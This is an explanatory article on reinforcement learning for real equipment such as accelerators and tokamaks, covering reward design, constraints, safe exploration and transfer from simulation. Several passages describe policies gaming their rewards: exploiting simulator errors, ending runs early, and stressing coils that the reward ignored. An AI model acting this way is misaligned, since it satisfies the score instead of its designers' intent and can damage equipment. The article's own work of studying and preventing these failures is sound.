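# Reinforcement learning on real experimental equipment: specifying rewards and exploring safely

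## How reinforcement learning runs an experiment, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. Many of its best-known successes came in games and simulations, where a bad move does no damage. Researchers now also use it to run physical equipment, including particle accelerators, automated chemistry laboratories, walking robots, and tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines that hold hot plasma in magnetic fields for fusion research. Mistakes on this equipment can waste scarce machine time or break something.

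### The loop of measurement, action and reward

In a small accelerator task, a beam of electrons hits a screen a few millimetres from its centre, and two magnets upstream can push the beam sideways and up or down. At each step, a camera measures the position of the spot, the program sets new magnet currents, and the spot moves. The program then receives a number called the reward, here minus the distance in millimetres between the spot and the centre, and the cycle repeats. The policy is the rule that turns measurements into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that the program receives more reward.

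Training looks beyond the next step. It maximises the return, which adds up the rewards of a whole run (an "episode"):

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the beam starts 4 mm off centre. One policy brings it to 2, then 1, then 0 mm, and another to 3, then 0, then 0 mm. Without discounting, both returns are −3. With γ = 0.9 the first return is −2.9 and the second is still −3, so training favours the policy that gets closer sooner. Real machines are noisy and runs differ, so training maximises the expected return, which is the average over many runs. It is usually written J(π), where π is the policy.

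A specification failure occurs when the written reward or constraints permit or favour behaviour the designers did not want. For example, the beam reward depends only on the position of the spot, so a policy that holds a magnet at its maximum current scores as well as one that puts the spot in the same place with less current. Reward hacking is a specification failure in which the reward rises but the intended result does not improve. If the camera software returned a distance of zero whenever it found no spot, the highest-scoring policy would steer the beam off the screen. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes such a solution as one that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent.

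### Why trial and error is expensive on hardware

A policy that always repeats the best action found so far will miss better ones. RL algorithms therefore explore by trying actions other than the current best. The simplest method sometimes picks an action at random. Amodei and colleagues point out that common methods of this kind do nothing to avoid dangerous situations. A bad action loses a few points in a video game, but it may fly a robot helicopter into the ground. They add that more systematic exploration, which follows one untested plan for a long time, could do more harm than scattered random actions. Safe exploration means trying to learn from new actions while keeping the equipment within its limits.

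The number of trials also matters. According to the slides for *Reinforcement learning for particle accelerators* (Santamaria Garcia, Eichler and colleagues, 2025), training takes between a thousand and a million interactions in simulation, and about a thousand on a live accelerator. Only a handful of accelerator teams have trained on a live machine. The accompanying review, *Reinforcement Learning in Particle Accelerators* (Santamaria Garcia, Xu and colleagues), describes a beam-steering policy at CERN's AWAKE accelerator that learned in about 350 interactions. The review attributes this to a favourable task, with few quantities to control, a smooth and informative reward, and short episodes.

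The damage a bad action can do depends on the machine. In a tokamak, loss of control can cause a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma that subjects the vessel to heat and strong magnetic forces. A mis-steered accelerator beam can hit and damage nearby components. In a chemistry laboratory, the wrong mixture or temperature can start a runaway reaction, release toxic gas or block the tubing, and even a harmless failure uses up material. A robot can fall, wreck its motors or hit a person.

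### Five ways to express a limit

Suppose the designers want to keep a magnet current below a limit. They can write the limit as a penalty, a termination condition or a constraint, which shape the policy during training. They can also enforce it with a safety filter or an interlock, which act while the machine runs.

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the current exceeds the limit. It is the easiest option because it needs no change to the learning algorithm.

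A termination condition ends a training run when the system crosses the limit, usually with a large penalty. In *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), for example, a robot's episode ends as soon as its hip joint turns faster than 2.0 radians per second. Termination discourages the policy from crossing the limit because it can no longer collect reward once the run ends. Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022), who trained a wearable walking robot to recover from pushes in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this works only if the reward is always positive. If the reward is negative, ending the run early gives a better score, so the policy learns to do that. The beam example has this flaw because its reward never rises above zero. If a run ended whenever the beam left the screen, with no further penalty, losing the beam would be the quickest way to stop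 the score from falling.

Termination can also be too strict. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 limits. When any violation ended the run, the policies collected no reward. The team then made the chance of termination grow with the size of the violation. In simulation, the resulting policies walked well but still broke the torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a competing method.

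A constraint is a limit on a physical quantity that the designers state separately from the reward. The training algorithm maximises the return subject to this limit. How strictly the algorithm enforces the limit depends on the mathematical form of the constraint, as a later example shows.

A safety filter checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces those that it predicts will break a limit. In a simple version that Amodei and colleagues describe, a fixed climbing routine takes over from the policy whenever a helicopter comes too close to the ground. They think this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. A filter can guarantee that the policy and filter together are safe, provided that its predictions hold. But Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a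 filter does not by itself find the best policy within the limits. The policy may keep proposing actions that the filter has to replace.

An interlock automatically stops or blocks the machine when a signal leaves its permitted range. It is separate from the learner and works the same way whether a person or a policy sets the controls. It needs only a working sensor and enough time to act, not a model of the policy, but the experiment stops each time it acts. In many plants, industrial safety standards govern its design. Santamaria Garcia and colleagues regard penalties and filters as "soft" safety and see no way to ensure hard safety when a policy explores a large, continuous range of states. They recommend training on a live accelerator only if the machine is a safe one, such as a low-energy electron machine, or has an excellent interlock system.

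### A penalty sets a price

Suppose that one magnet setting adds 1 unit of reward per run but trips the machine, meaning that it sets off the interlock, in 2% of runs. With a penalty of P units per trip, using this setting changes the expected return by

1 − 0.02P.

The result is positive when P is below 50. At P = 40 the setting still gains 0.2 units per run on average, so a perfectly trained policy will use it every time and trip the machine about once in fifty runs. At P = 60 the setting loses 0.2 units per run on average, so the policy avoids it. The penalty therefore prevents these trips only if it is large enough to outweigh the setting's extra reward.

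The right penalty depends on the gain and the trip rate, which designers seldom know beforehand. The threshold rises to 100 if the setting gains 2 units instead of 1, or if the trip rate falls to 1%. Rarer trips therefore need larger penalties.

A penalty also cannot produce a compromise here. Suppose an operator would accept one trip in a hundred runs, and so wants the policy to use the setting half the time. The best policy always uses the setting when P is below 50 units and never uses it when P is above 50, so no value of P makes using it half the time the single best policy. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for the problem of minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The correct answer is x = arcsin ε. A penalty coefficient below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit. A coefficient above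 1 gives x = 0, which puts sin x below the limit but makes cos x as large as it can be.

They also object on grounds of accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas anyone can see a change in a stated limit. Their argument covers only requirements that are not negotiable. For a preference, such as smoother magnet changes, they accept that a penalty may be better.

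### A limit on an average does not forbid a single violation

The standard way to write a constraint into training is the constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward, each step carries a cost, for instance 1 for every trip. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected cumulative cost of a run and d is the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed an algorithm that solves this problem approximately for neural-network policies. Their motivating case was a factory robot arm that might damage itself or the plant around it. Another common method maximises J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above d and falls when it is below. It acts as a penalty whose size the algorithm keeps correcting. In the magnet example,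 d = 0.01 describes the compromise that no fixed penalty could single out: the policy may use the risky setting in half the runs.

But the limit applies to the average cost, so individual runs can exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs and 100 in each of the other 10. Its average is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one run in ten reaches four times the limit. They then tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average. The algorithm of Achiam and colleagues met it on one task, with an average of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. On real equipment, one such run may destroy the machine.

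A stricter choice of cost and limit narrows the gap. If the cost is 1 for every step outside the safe range, the probability of any violation in a run cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps, so a limit of d = 0.01 allows a violation in at most one run in a hundred. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to relate the different kinds of constraint. Designers can also bound the probability directly, as Mestres and colleagues do, by requiring the system to stay in the safe range for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. The strictest of the survey's seven forms of constraint require the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1, which no finite number of test runs on a real machine can confirm.

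Training on the equipment itself is also difficult because many algorithms satisfy their constraints only once training has converged and may violate them before then, according to Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm of Achiam and colleagues does better, but its theoretical guarantee still allows an update to exceed the limit d by an amount that grows with the size of the update. Staying safe from the first run requires prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues assume an approximate model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that meets the limit under every model within that bound.

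### Learning away from the machine

Because of these risks, most teams do some or all of the training off the real equipment, usually in a simulator. The simulation-to-hardware gap is the difference between how the simulated and real machines respond to the same actions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's return in simulation and in reality. A policy can score highly in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, and the paper warns that running such a policy on a robot can endanger the robot and people nearby.

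Domain randomisation varies the simulator's uncertain parameters during training so that the policy works across a range of their values. In an accelerator, these parameters might be the misalignment of the magnets and the shape of the incoming beam. The method protects only against errors in the parameters that the designers chose to vary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this limit as a reason to test transfer directly on real hardware.

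Zero-shot transfer means running a policy trained in simulation on hardware with no further training. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, define it as having an adaptation budget of zero, and note that the training beforehand still takes resources. They also describe an early attempt with a four-legged robot in which randomising the dynamics was not enough, and the policy transferred only after the researchers improved their model of the motors.

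Offline RL trains a policy from recorded data without new trials on the machine. This removes the danger of exploration during training, but the data contain little or no evidence about untried actions.

A learned model is a simulator fitted to recorded data instead of derived from physics. It helps where the physics is too slow to compute or poorly understood, and it can sharply reduce the number of real trials. At the FERMI free-electron laser in Italy, policies trained with such models needed fewer than 1,100 real data points. But Santamaria Garcia and colleagues call these methods brittle in practice, because the policy depends closely on the quality of the model, which is hard to calibrate.

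## Shaping plasma in the TCV tokamak with a policy trained in simulation

The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, is a research tokamak that can hold plasmas of many shapes. In 2022 the centre and the AI company DeepMind reported that a single neural network, trained entirely in a simulator, had taken over its magnetic control during experiments. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes each step, from writing the goals to running the network on the tokamak.

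### The coils and the vertical instability

TCV's vessel is 1.5 m high and about half a metre wide, and 19 control circuits shape the magnetic field in it. Two ohmic circuits act like the primary winding of a transformer. Changing their current induces a current around the ring of plasma. Sixteen coils, eight on the inner side of the ring and eight on the outer side, set the plasma's position and shape. The last circuit sits inside the vessel and quickly corrects the plasma's vertical position. Changing the current in one coil can shift the plasma's current, position and shape together.

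Experimenters often want a plasma that is taller than it is wide, because elongation helps it to hold heat. To stretch the plasma, coils above and below it carry current in the same direction as the plasma's own, and parallel currents attract. At the midpoint the two pulls cancel. If the plasma drifts upwards, the pull from above grows and the pull from below weakens, so the drift speeds up. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, express this through the decay index

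n = −(R/B_z) · ∂B_z/∂R,

where R is the distance from the machine's central axis and B_z is the vertical magnetic field. High elongation goes with a negative index, and any vertical displacement then grows exponentially unless a controller corrects it.

On TCV, the growth rate was 150 Hz at an elongation (height divided by width) of 1.44, and more than 1.4 kHz at 1.9. At 1.4 kHz, a displacement grows 2.7-fold every 0.7 ms. A controller that acts every 0.1 ms can respond about seven times in that interval.

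In conventional control systems, engineers calculate coil currents in advance and then add separate feedback loops for the plasma current, radial position and vertical position. These loops usually use PID controllers, which base each correction on the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. An outer loop estimates the plasma's shape in real time and corrects it. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that such systems usually work, but each new plasma shape takes substantial expert effort. Their policy replaces all of this with one network, which reads 92 measurements of magnetic field, magnetic flux and coil current, together with the targets for the experiment, and sets 19 voltages 10,000 times a second.

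### Training without the machine

*Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (Google DeepMind, 2022) reports that TCV can hold a plasma for up to three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to reset. An hour of machine time would therefore give at most about 12 seconds of experience. The team instead trained the policy in FGE, a simulator that computes the currents in the coils and vessel and the balance between plasma pressure and magnetic force.

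Simulating one second of plasma during training takes about five hours on one processor core, according to *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same two institutions. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of the simulator at once, and a policy usually took one to three days to train.

They used an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow an action. The actor, which is the policy, changes its actions to raise that estimate. Only the actor runs on TCV, where it has 50 microseconds to compute each set of voltages, so the critic can be much larger. Their critic also had a memory of earlier steps, which helped it infer parts of the plasma's state that can't be determined from a single set of measurements. Policies trained with a memoryless critic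 did worse, even when that critic had nearly five times as many parameters.

### Turning many objectives into one reward

A shaped plasma has to meet several goals at once. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists 18 kinds of reward component, including the plasma current, the elongation, the coil currents and the distance between the actual and desired plasma boundary.

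At each step, the training program computes the difference between the actual and target value for each objective. It then converts each error into a quality between 0 and 1. For the plasma boundary, Tracey and colleagues give the original settings: an error of 0.5 cm or less scores 1, and an error of 5 cm scores 0.1. Above 0.5 cm the quality is

q = 2 / (1 + 19^((e − 0.5)/4.5)),

where e is the error in centimetres. An error of 2 cm scores 0.55. The curve gives the policy some signal even when the error is large, early in training, and still pays for greater precision later.

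The program then combines the weighted qualities into one reward between 0 and 1 and scales it so that one second of perfect control earns a total of 100. Each second has 10,000 steps, so a perfect step earns 0.01.

The combining rule determines which errors are most worth correcting. Suppose two equally weighted objectives have qualities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy can raise either by 0.1. The table compares three rules.

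| Combining rule | Score at 0.9 and 0.1 | Weak objective rises to 0.2 | Strong objective rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Geometric mean | 0.300 | 0.424 | 0.316 |
| SmoothMax, α = −5 | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.110 |

The arithmetic mean rises by the same amount for either improvement. It would also be 0.5 for a policy that met one objective perfectly and failed the other completely, for instance by holding the plasma current exactly while the boundary drifted away. The geometric mean, which for two objectives is the square root of the product of their scores, would be zero for that policy. In the example, it rises almost eight times as much when the weak objective improves as when the strong one does.

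Degrave and colleagues used either a weighted geometric mean or SmoothMax, which is

S = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the qualities and the wᵢ their weights. When α is well below zero, the score stays close to the worst quality. The rule has a quirk that the table shows: raising the strong objective to 1.0 slightly lowers the score, because a higher quality receives less weight in the average. The loss is tiny beside the gain from repairing the weak objective, but a designer who expects every improvement to pay would be wrong.

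Felici reports that the team went through some trial and error before finding one reward function that worked for most cases. Tracey (2023) says in the slides for a later talk, *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that the plasma became stable only after several iterations on the reward.

### Limits and regions to avoid

The designers wrote the operating limits as termination conditions. A simulated run ends if a coil current exceeds its maximum or if the edge safety factor breaks its limit. The edge safety factor is the number of times a magnetic field line near the plasma's edge travels the long way around the ring for each turn the short way. When it is too low, the plasma is prone to instabilities that can end in a disruption. Runs also end when the plasma strays too far from its target or the simulator's equations fail to converge. The program checks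 these conditions at each of the five small time steps the simulator takes for every action.

Each termination brings a large negative reward. Every other reward lies between 0 and 1, so the policy cannot improve its score by ending a run early, a problem that Duburcq and colleagues found with negative rewards.

The discount factor of 0.99 limits how far in advance the termination penalty can influence the policy. A reward 10 ms (100 steps) ahead is weighted at 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 50 ms ahead at less than 1%. If a coil current rises slowly towards its maximum over half a second, the penalty has almost no influence until the last few tens of milliseconds. Reward components that depend directly on the coil currents can give an earlier signal.

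Some terminations and rewards protect against the simulator's errors. Degrave and colleagues knew of regions where FGE represents the plasma badly and a policy could exploit the errors. They ended runs or lowered the reward in those regions so that the policy learned to stay out, a method they call "learned-region avoidance". It covers only the faults that the designers already know about.

The team also used the reward to work around a fault in the power supplies. When the current in a coil changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage, the supply can stick at zero current for an extended period. The team found this hard to model, so they added a reward component that penalizes coil currents near zero. The trained policy requests a higher voltage when a current has to cross zero, so the crossing is quick. A penalty suits this problem better than a ban because currents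 sometimes have to cross zero, and the penalty grows with the time spent near it.

### Preparing for the real machine

FGE does not calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma. It needs values for the plasma's resistivity, its normalised pressure and the safety factor at its centre, which sets how sharply the current peaks there. These values are uncertain in a real discharge, so the team used domain randomisation to vary them between runs, within ranges identified from experimental data, and did not give the policy the values drawn for each run.

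The training environment also modeled the sensors and power supplies. Sensor readings reached the policy with a delay and Gaussian noise, both fitted to recordings from a steady plasma. The simulated power supplies had a fixed delay and a fixed voltage error, plus an offset that changed from run to run.

On TCV, a conventional controller forms the plasma and holds its position and current. The policy takes over at a set time, 0.0872 s in the main demonstration. It is transferred zero-shot from simulation to the tokamak, without further training, and runs without the random exploration it used in training.

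In that demonstration the policy stabilised the plasma current at 110 kA, raised it to 150 kA and stretched the plasma from an elongation of 1.24 to 1.44. It then moved the plasma vertically by 10 cm and created an X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself and from which exhaust flows to the wall. Finally it restored the plasma's starting shape and reduced the current for shutdown. Over the full window from 0.1 to 1.0 s, the root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kA in current and 0.75 cm in shape, within the team's targets of 5 kA and 2 cm. The method that reconstructs the boundary after a discharge is accurate to about 1 cm, so it could not resolve a much smaller shape error.

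Other policies held shapes that were harder to control. One kept an elongation of 1.9 with a shape error of 1.6 cm. Another produced a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points close together. It reduced the distance between them from 34 cm to 6.6 cm, with an X-point error of 3.7 cm. A third held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 ms.

### What the policies did when the reward left room

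Degrave and colleagues argue that a good reward specifies as little as possible, to give the algorithm the most freedom. They rewarded one policy only for the plasma's position and current, not for its shape. The policy produced a rounder plasma, with low elongation, which eliminated the vertical instability.

The result was harmless because the reward covered everything the experimenters wanted in that run. They did not need an elongated plasma, and a round one is easier to hold and less likely to disrupt. If they had wanted the better heat confinement of a tall plasma but had forgotten to include elongation in the reward, the same policy would have earned the same high score while spoiling the experiment. This would have been easy to fix, because elongation was already an available reward component and they would have seen the wrong shape in the reconstruction afterwards.

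The same freedom also caused a problem. The initial reward had no component for keeping the currents in the two ohmic coils similar, and the policy used some of the shaping coils in place of one ohmic coil. This had the right effect on the plasma but put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The reward was misspecified because it measured only what happened to the plasma. The team added a component that rewards keeping the two ohmic currents close together.

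The policy also had a steady bias, with some quantities settling slightly off target and staying there. It computes each set of voltages from the present measurements alone, so it has no record of how long an error has lasted. A PID controller tracks this with its integral term, which keeps growing until the error disappears.

### Tighter rewards and a record of past errors

Tracey and colleagues gave the policy a substitute for the integral term. They added one more input, the average error in plasma current since the start of the run:

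(1/t) · Σ eᵢ, summed from i = 1 to t,

where eᵢ is the error at step i. A network with its own memory could compute something similar, but it would be more likely to overfit the simulator. In three simulated training runs, the extra input considerably reduced the bias in plasma current, at the cost of slightly larger shape errors. The discharges that they report on TCV did not test this change.

They also found that the original reward did not encourage the policy to reduce the shape error below 0.5 cm, because any smaller error already scored the full 1. They changed the settings so that only an error of zero scores 1 and an error of 2.5 cm scores 0.1, which gives an error of 0.5 cm a score of 0.71. In simulation, this cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm, or by 65%, on the simple task of holding a plasma in its existing shape.

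Policies trained from the start with the tighter reward usually failed to form the snowflake at all. An X-point error of 5 cm scores 0.1 under the loose reward and less than 0.01 under the tight one, so a policy that is still far from the target gains almost no reward by getting closer. SmoothMax made this worse because the near-zero score dominated the total, so progress on everything else barely raised it. Training first with the loose reward and then with the tight one worked, and reduced the X-point error from 0.67 to 0.29 cm. Tightening the reward gradually during training on the simple task brought no significant gain.

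The team then compared three policies for the simple task on TCV, with one discharge each.

| Policy | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Baseline with updated training software | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Tighter reward | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The tighter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity in that discharge was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise policy tolerated this less well. Because each of the last two policies was tested in only one discharge, their ranking is uncertain, but both had errors at least twice as large on TCV as in simulation. The reward described the right goal, but the simulator was no longer accurate enough for further improvements in simulation to carry over to the machine.

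The snowflake policy also had a mixed result. Its X-point error on TCV was 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm in the earlier experiment. But 0.58 s after the handover, the plasma's vertical oscillations grew, its boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points, and the plasma disrupted. The 1.74 cm error covers only the period before the policy lost control, so it leaves out the most important failure.

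A third change shortened training. The team split a long discharge into pieces and used groups of simulators to train on each piece from the start, which cut the time to near-perfect control from about 40 hours to 10. This risked a specification failure. Because coil currents reset between pieces, a policy might learn to drive them hard without facing the consequences later in the discharge. Some simulators therefore kept running the complete discharge. The problem did not appear in simulation, and a test on TCV went as expected.

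### Physics simulators on other tokamaks

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, applied the approach to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. They trained in a physics simulator, with a reward that uses SmoothMax to combine the errors in the plasma's boundary, centre and X-point. A run ends when the plasma is more than 16 cm from its target shape. Other teams have used models learned from past discharges, rather than a physics simulator, to control DIII-D and the ramp-down of TCV plasmas.

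The first policies worked on the machine without further tuning, but one of them let the outer edge of the plasma move much closer to the wall. The heating was stronger than in the reference discharge, so the plasma's pressure was higher, and the policy also drove 15% less total current through the shaping coils. In training, the simulated plasma had cooled during every run because the simulator included no external heating. The reward already penalised boundary errors, so changing it would not have helped. The team instead changed the training conditions, holding the temperature steady within each run at a level that varied between runs. The new policies kept the average boundary error below 1.2 cm in most cases, and changes in heating no longer visibly affected the plasma's position. The height of the X-point was still off by about 4 cm.

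The EXL-50U, a compact tokamak that the Chinese company ENN operates, shows what is at stake in vertical control. In a recent series of 251 discharges, 38% ended in disruptions, and loss of vertical position accounted for 77% of the identified causes. Xing and colleagues trained a policy for this one task. It reads the plasma's vertical displacement Z and sets the voltage on a stabilising coil. The reward at each step is the reduction in displacement,

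rₜ = |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|,

and a run ends if the displacement reaches 5 cm.

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the first displacement minus the last. If the plasma starts 10 mm off centre, a run that finishes at the centre scores 10, one that finishes where it began scores 0, and one that ends at the 50 mm limit scores −40. Oscillations don't change the total, because moving back towards the centre adds as much reward as moving away subtracted. Discounting partly fixes this by making displacement lower the total throughout the run. The formula also avoids the early-termination trap without a separate penalty. Rewards can be negative, but no run that stays within the limit scores as badly as one that goes straight to it.

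In a simulated test on a discharge that it had not trained on, the policy alone had about twice the time-weighted error of the PID controller. Adding an integral term reduced the policy's error to less than half of the PID controller's. The policy has since run on the real EXL-50U in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable while it was in control. For seven of them, the team compared 100 ms under the PID controller with the next 100 ms under the policy. Both typically had average errors of 1 to 5 mm, and the policy used less coil voltage in all seven, although its reward did not encourage this. The comparison is not quite even, because the policy always took over a plasma that the PID controller was already controlling. In one discharge the policy stayed in control as the plasma current began to ramp down, and its tracking became clearly worse.

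### A simulated test of wrong models and wrong sensors

In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) studied how well a policy performs when its simulator or measurements are wrong. They worked only in simulation, with a plasma the size of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. The policy adjusts the plasma current, heating power and elongation to hold the plasma's stored thermal energy and edge safety factor at their targets. The reward multiplies the quality scores for these two quantities, and a failed step gives a reward of −1.

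The policy brought both quantities within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 tests. Most failures came when the energy target was high, because current and heating had reached their maximum and the policy could not meet both targets. In those cases, it usually kept the energy close to its target but not the safety factor.

The scaling of the reward explains that preference. Each quality falls to 0.1 at an error of 200 MJ in energy or 2.0 in safety factor. For targets of 400 MJ and 3.0, a 5% error in energy alone reduces the reward by about 15%, and a 5% error in safety factor alone reduces it by about 11%. The two scales therefore set how much error in one goal could be traded for error in the other, whether or not the designers intended it. In these failures the safety factor was too high, which is generally more stable than too low. Training for TCV included a hard limit on the safety factor,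 and such a limit would be safer wherever a low value could cause a disruption.

Choi and colleagues tested the policy on physics that differed from its training by replacing the heat transport model and changing several plasma settings. The typical relative error rose from 3.2% to 5.3% with one replacement model and to 4.3% with another. These increases are modest, but the policy came from a single training run and the replacement models were also simulators.

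The sensor test is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. The team added a constant error of up to 50 MJ to the energy measurement. The policy brought the measured value back to the 270 MJ target each time, which shows that it responds to feedback rather than replaying memorised settings. But the true energy then missed the target by roughly the sensor error. When the sensor read 50 MJ too low, the plasma ended at about 318 MJ. A conventional feedback loop using the same sensor would miss in the same way, and only an independent measurement could reveal the mistake.

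### The case for conventional controllers

The strongest practical argument for PID control is that engineers can see what each part does. Felici notes that a PID controller's parameters usually relate clearly to some aspect of performance, while the RL policy is a black box. If a PID loop oscillates, an engineer can adjust a gain between discharges. To correct an RL policy, the team has to change the reward or the simulator and train again, often for a day or more. Tracey adds that integral control nominally removes steady errors, which an RL policy is not guaranteed to do.

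The evidence for better performance is also thin. On TCV, Degrave and colleagues measured how closely their policies met the targets, but didn't compare them with a conventional controller running the same discharge. They think existing methods could probably also have held the two separate plasmas, after a great deal of design work. The EXL-50U team did make a direct comparison, and found that their policy was similarly accurate and used less coil voltage.

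RL mainly makes it quicker to produce a new plasma shape. For the two-plasma experiment, the TCV team wrote a new reward and changed the simulator's starting conditions, but did not need a new shape estimator or new feedback loops. The policy also handles interactions between coils, while separate feedback loops treat the coils as independent. These advantages depend on a good simulator and are most useful on a machine like TCV, where researchers keep changing the plasma's shape. A power plant that runs one plasma for months would benefit less often.

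All of these experiments kept the conventional controller on the machine. On TCV it creates the plasma before the policy takes over, and on the EXL-50U it resumes control afterwards. Degrave and colleagues give no guarantee that their policies avoid disruptions, and they advise using a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on any tokamak that could not tolerate a disruption. Subbotin and colleagues expect future plants to combine RL with other methods. They point out that a policy should work within the ranges of plasma conditions used in training. A plant could treat anything outside those ranges as a fault and hand over to its protection systems.

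## Controlling the DIII-D tokamak with models learned from past experiments

The magnetic control policies for TCV were trained in a simulator built on well-understood equations. No simulator of the same quality exists for the temperature and rotation inside the plasma. Several teams have therefore trained policies for the DIII-D tokamak in models fitted to its past discharges.

### Why temperature and rotation are hard to simulate

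A profile is how a quantity varies from the centre of the plasma to its edge. Rotation, for instance, is usually fastest at the centre. The shape of these profiles affects how well the plasma holds its heat and whether it stays stable, so operators want to control the whole curve, not just its average.

Physicists calculate profiles with transport codes, which model how heat, particles and momentum spread through the plasma. Char, Chung and colleagues (2024) explain in *Full Shot Predictions for the DIII-D Tokamak via Deep Recurrent Networks* that these processes run on different time scales, and that the codes need outside information, such as an estimate of the density at the edge. The codes are also slow, and still often inaccurate.

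In *Validating physics-based (ASTRA/TRANSP), data-driven (D3D+AUG), and physics+data hybrid models*, Abbate, Fable and colleagues tested two leading codes on more than 100 DIII-D discharges. They compared the codes with a formula that contains no physics, in which temperature rises exponentially from near the edge towards the core and is flat at the very centre. The codes predicted temperature profiles no better than the formula, while a neural network trained on past discharges did over 20% better. However, *Large-database cross-verification and validation of tokamak transport models using baselines for comparison* (2024) reports that the codes predicted the plasma's total stored energy significantly better than a simple formula.

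The network lost its advantage outside the range of its training data. When Abbate and colleagues trained it on plasma currents below 0.9 MA and tested it above 1.3 MA, it did worse than assuming that the profiles never change. When they trained it on currents up to 1.2 MA, it did as well as that assumption.

### How a learned model replaces the simulator

Char and colleagues fitted a neural network to 7,884 DIII-D discharges. The network predicts how the plasma's state will change over the next 25 ms from its current state and the current and next settings of the heating, gas and shape controls. Feeding each predicted state back into the network simulates a whole discharge. During RL training, the policy chooses the settings at each step, and the predicted state determines the reward.

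Like the critic used for TCV, the network has a memory of earlier steps. It also predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single value, which accounts for noise in the plasma and the sensors. To account for gaps in the data, researchers train several networks separately. Their predictions tend to be similar where there are many past discharges and to differ where there are few. When Char and colleagues ignored the predicted ranges and used only the average values, the simulated discharges varied far too little, and the true values fell outside the supposed 90% range much more than 10% of the time.

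### Errors that a policy can exploit

A policy can exploit errors in a learned model, as it can in any simulator. Suppose no past operator has combined strong microwave heating with a large puff of gas, and the model wrongly predicts that this combination holds the rotation exactly on target. The policy will learn to use it, score well in training and fail on the tokamak. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues call this model exploitation in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026).

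They guard against this with an ensemble of 25 models, each fitted to a different random sample of the past discharges. The training program picks one model at random for each simulated discharge. Suppose the untested combination earns 10 units in one model and loses 1 unit in each of the other 24. Training in the first model alone would teach the policy to use the combination. But the combination loses 0.56 units on average across the ensemble, so the policy learns to avoid it.

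Sonker and colleagues assume that the real tokamak behaves somewhere within the range the 25 models span. This assumption fails if all the models make the same mistake, which they could because they were trained on the same archive. If no recorded discharge contains a particular combination of conditions, every model is extrapolating when it predicts what will happen there.

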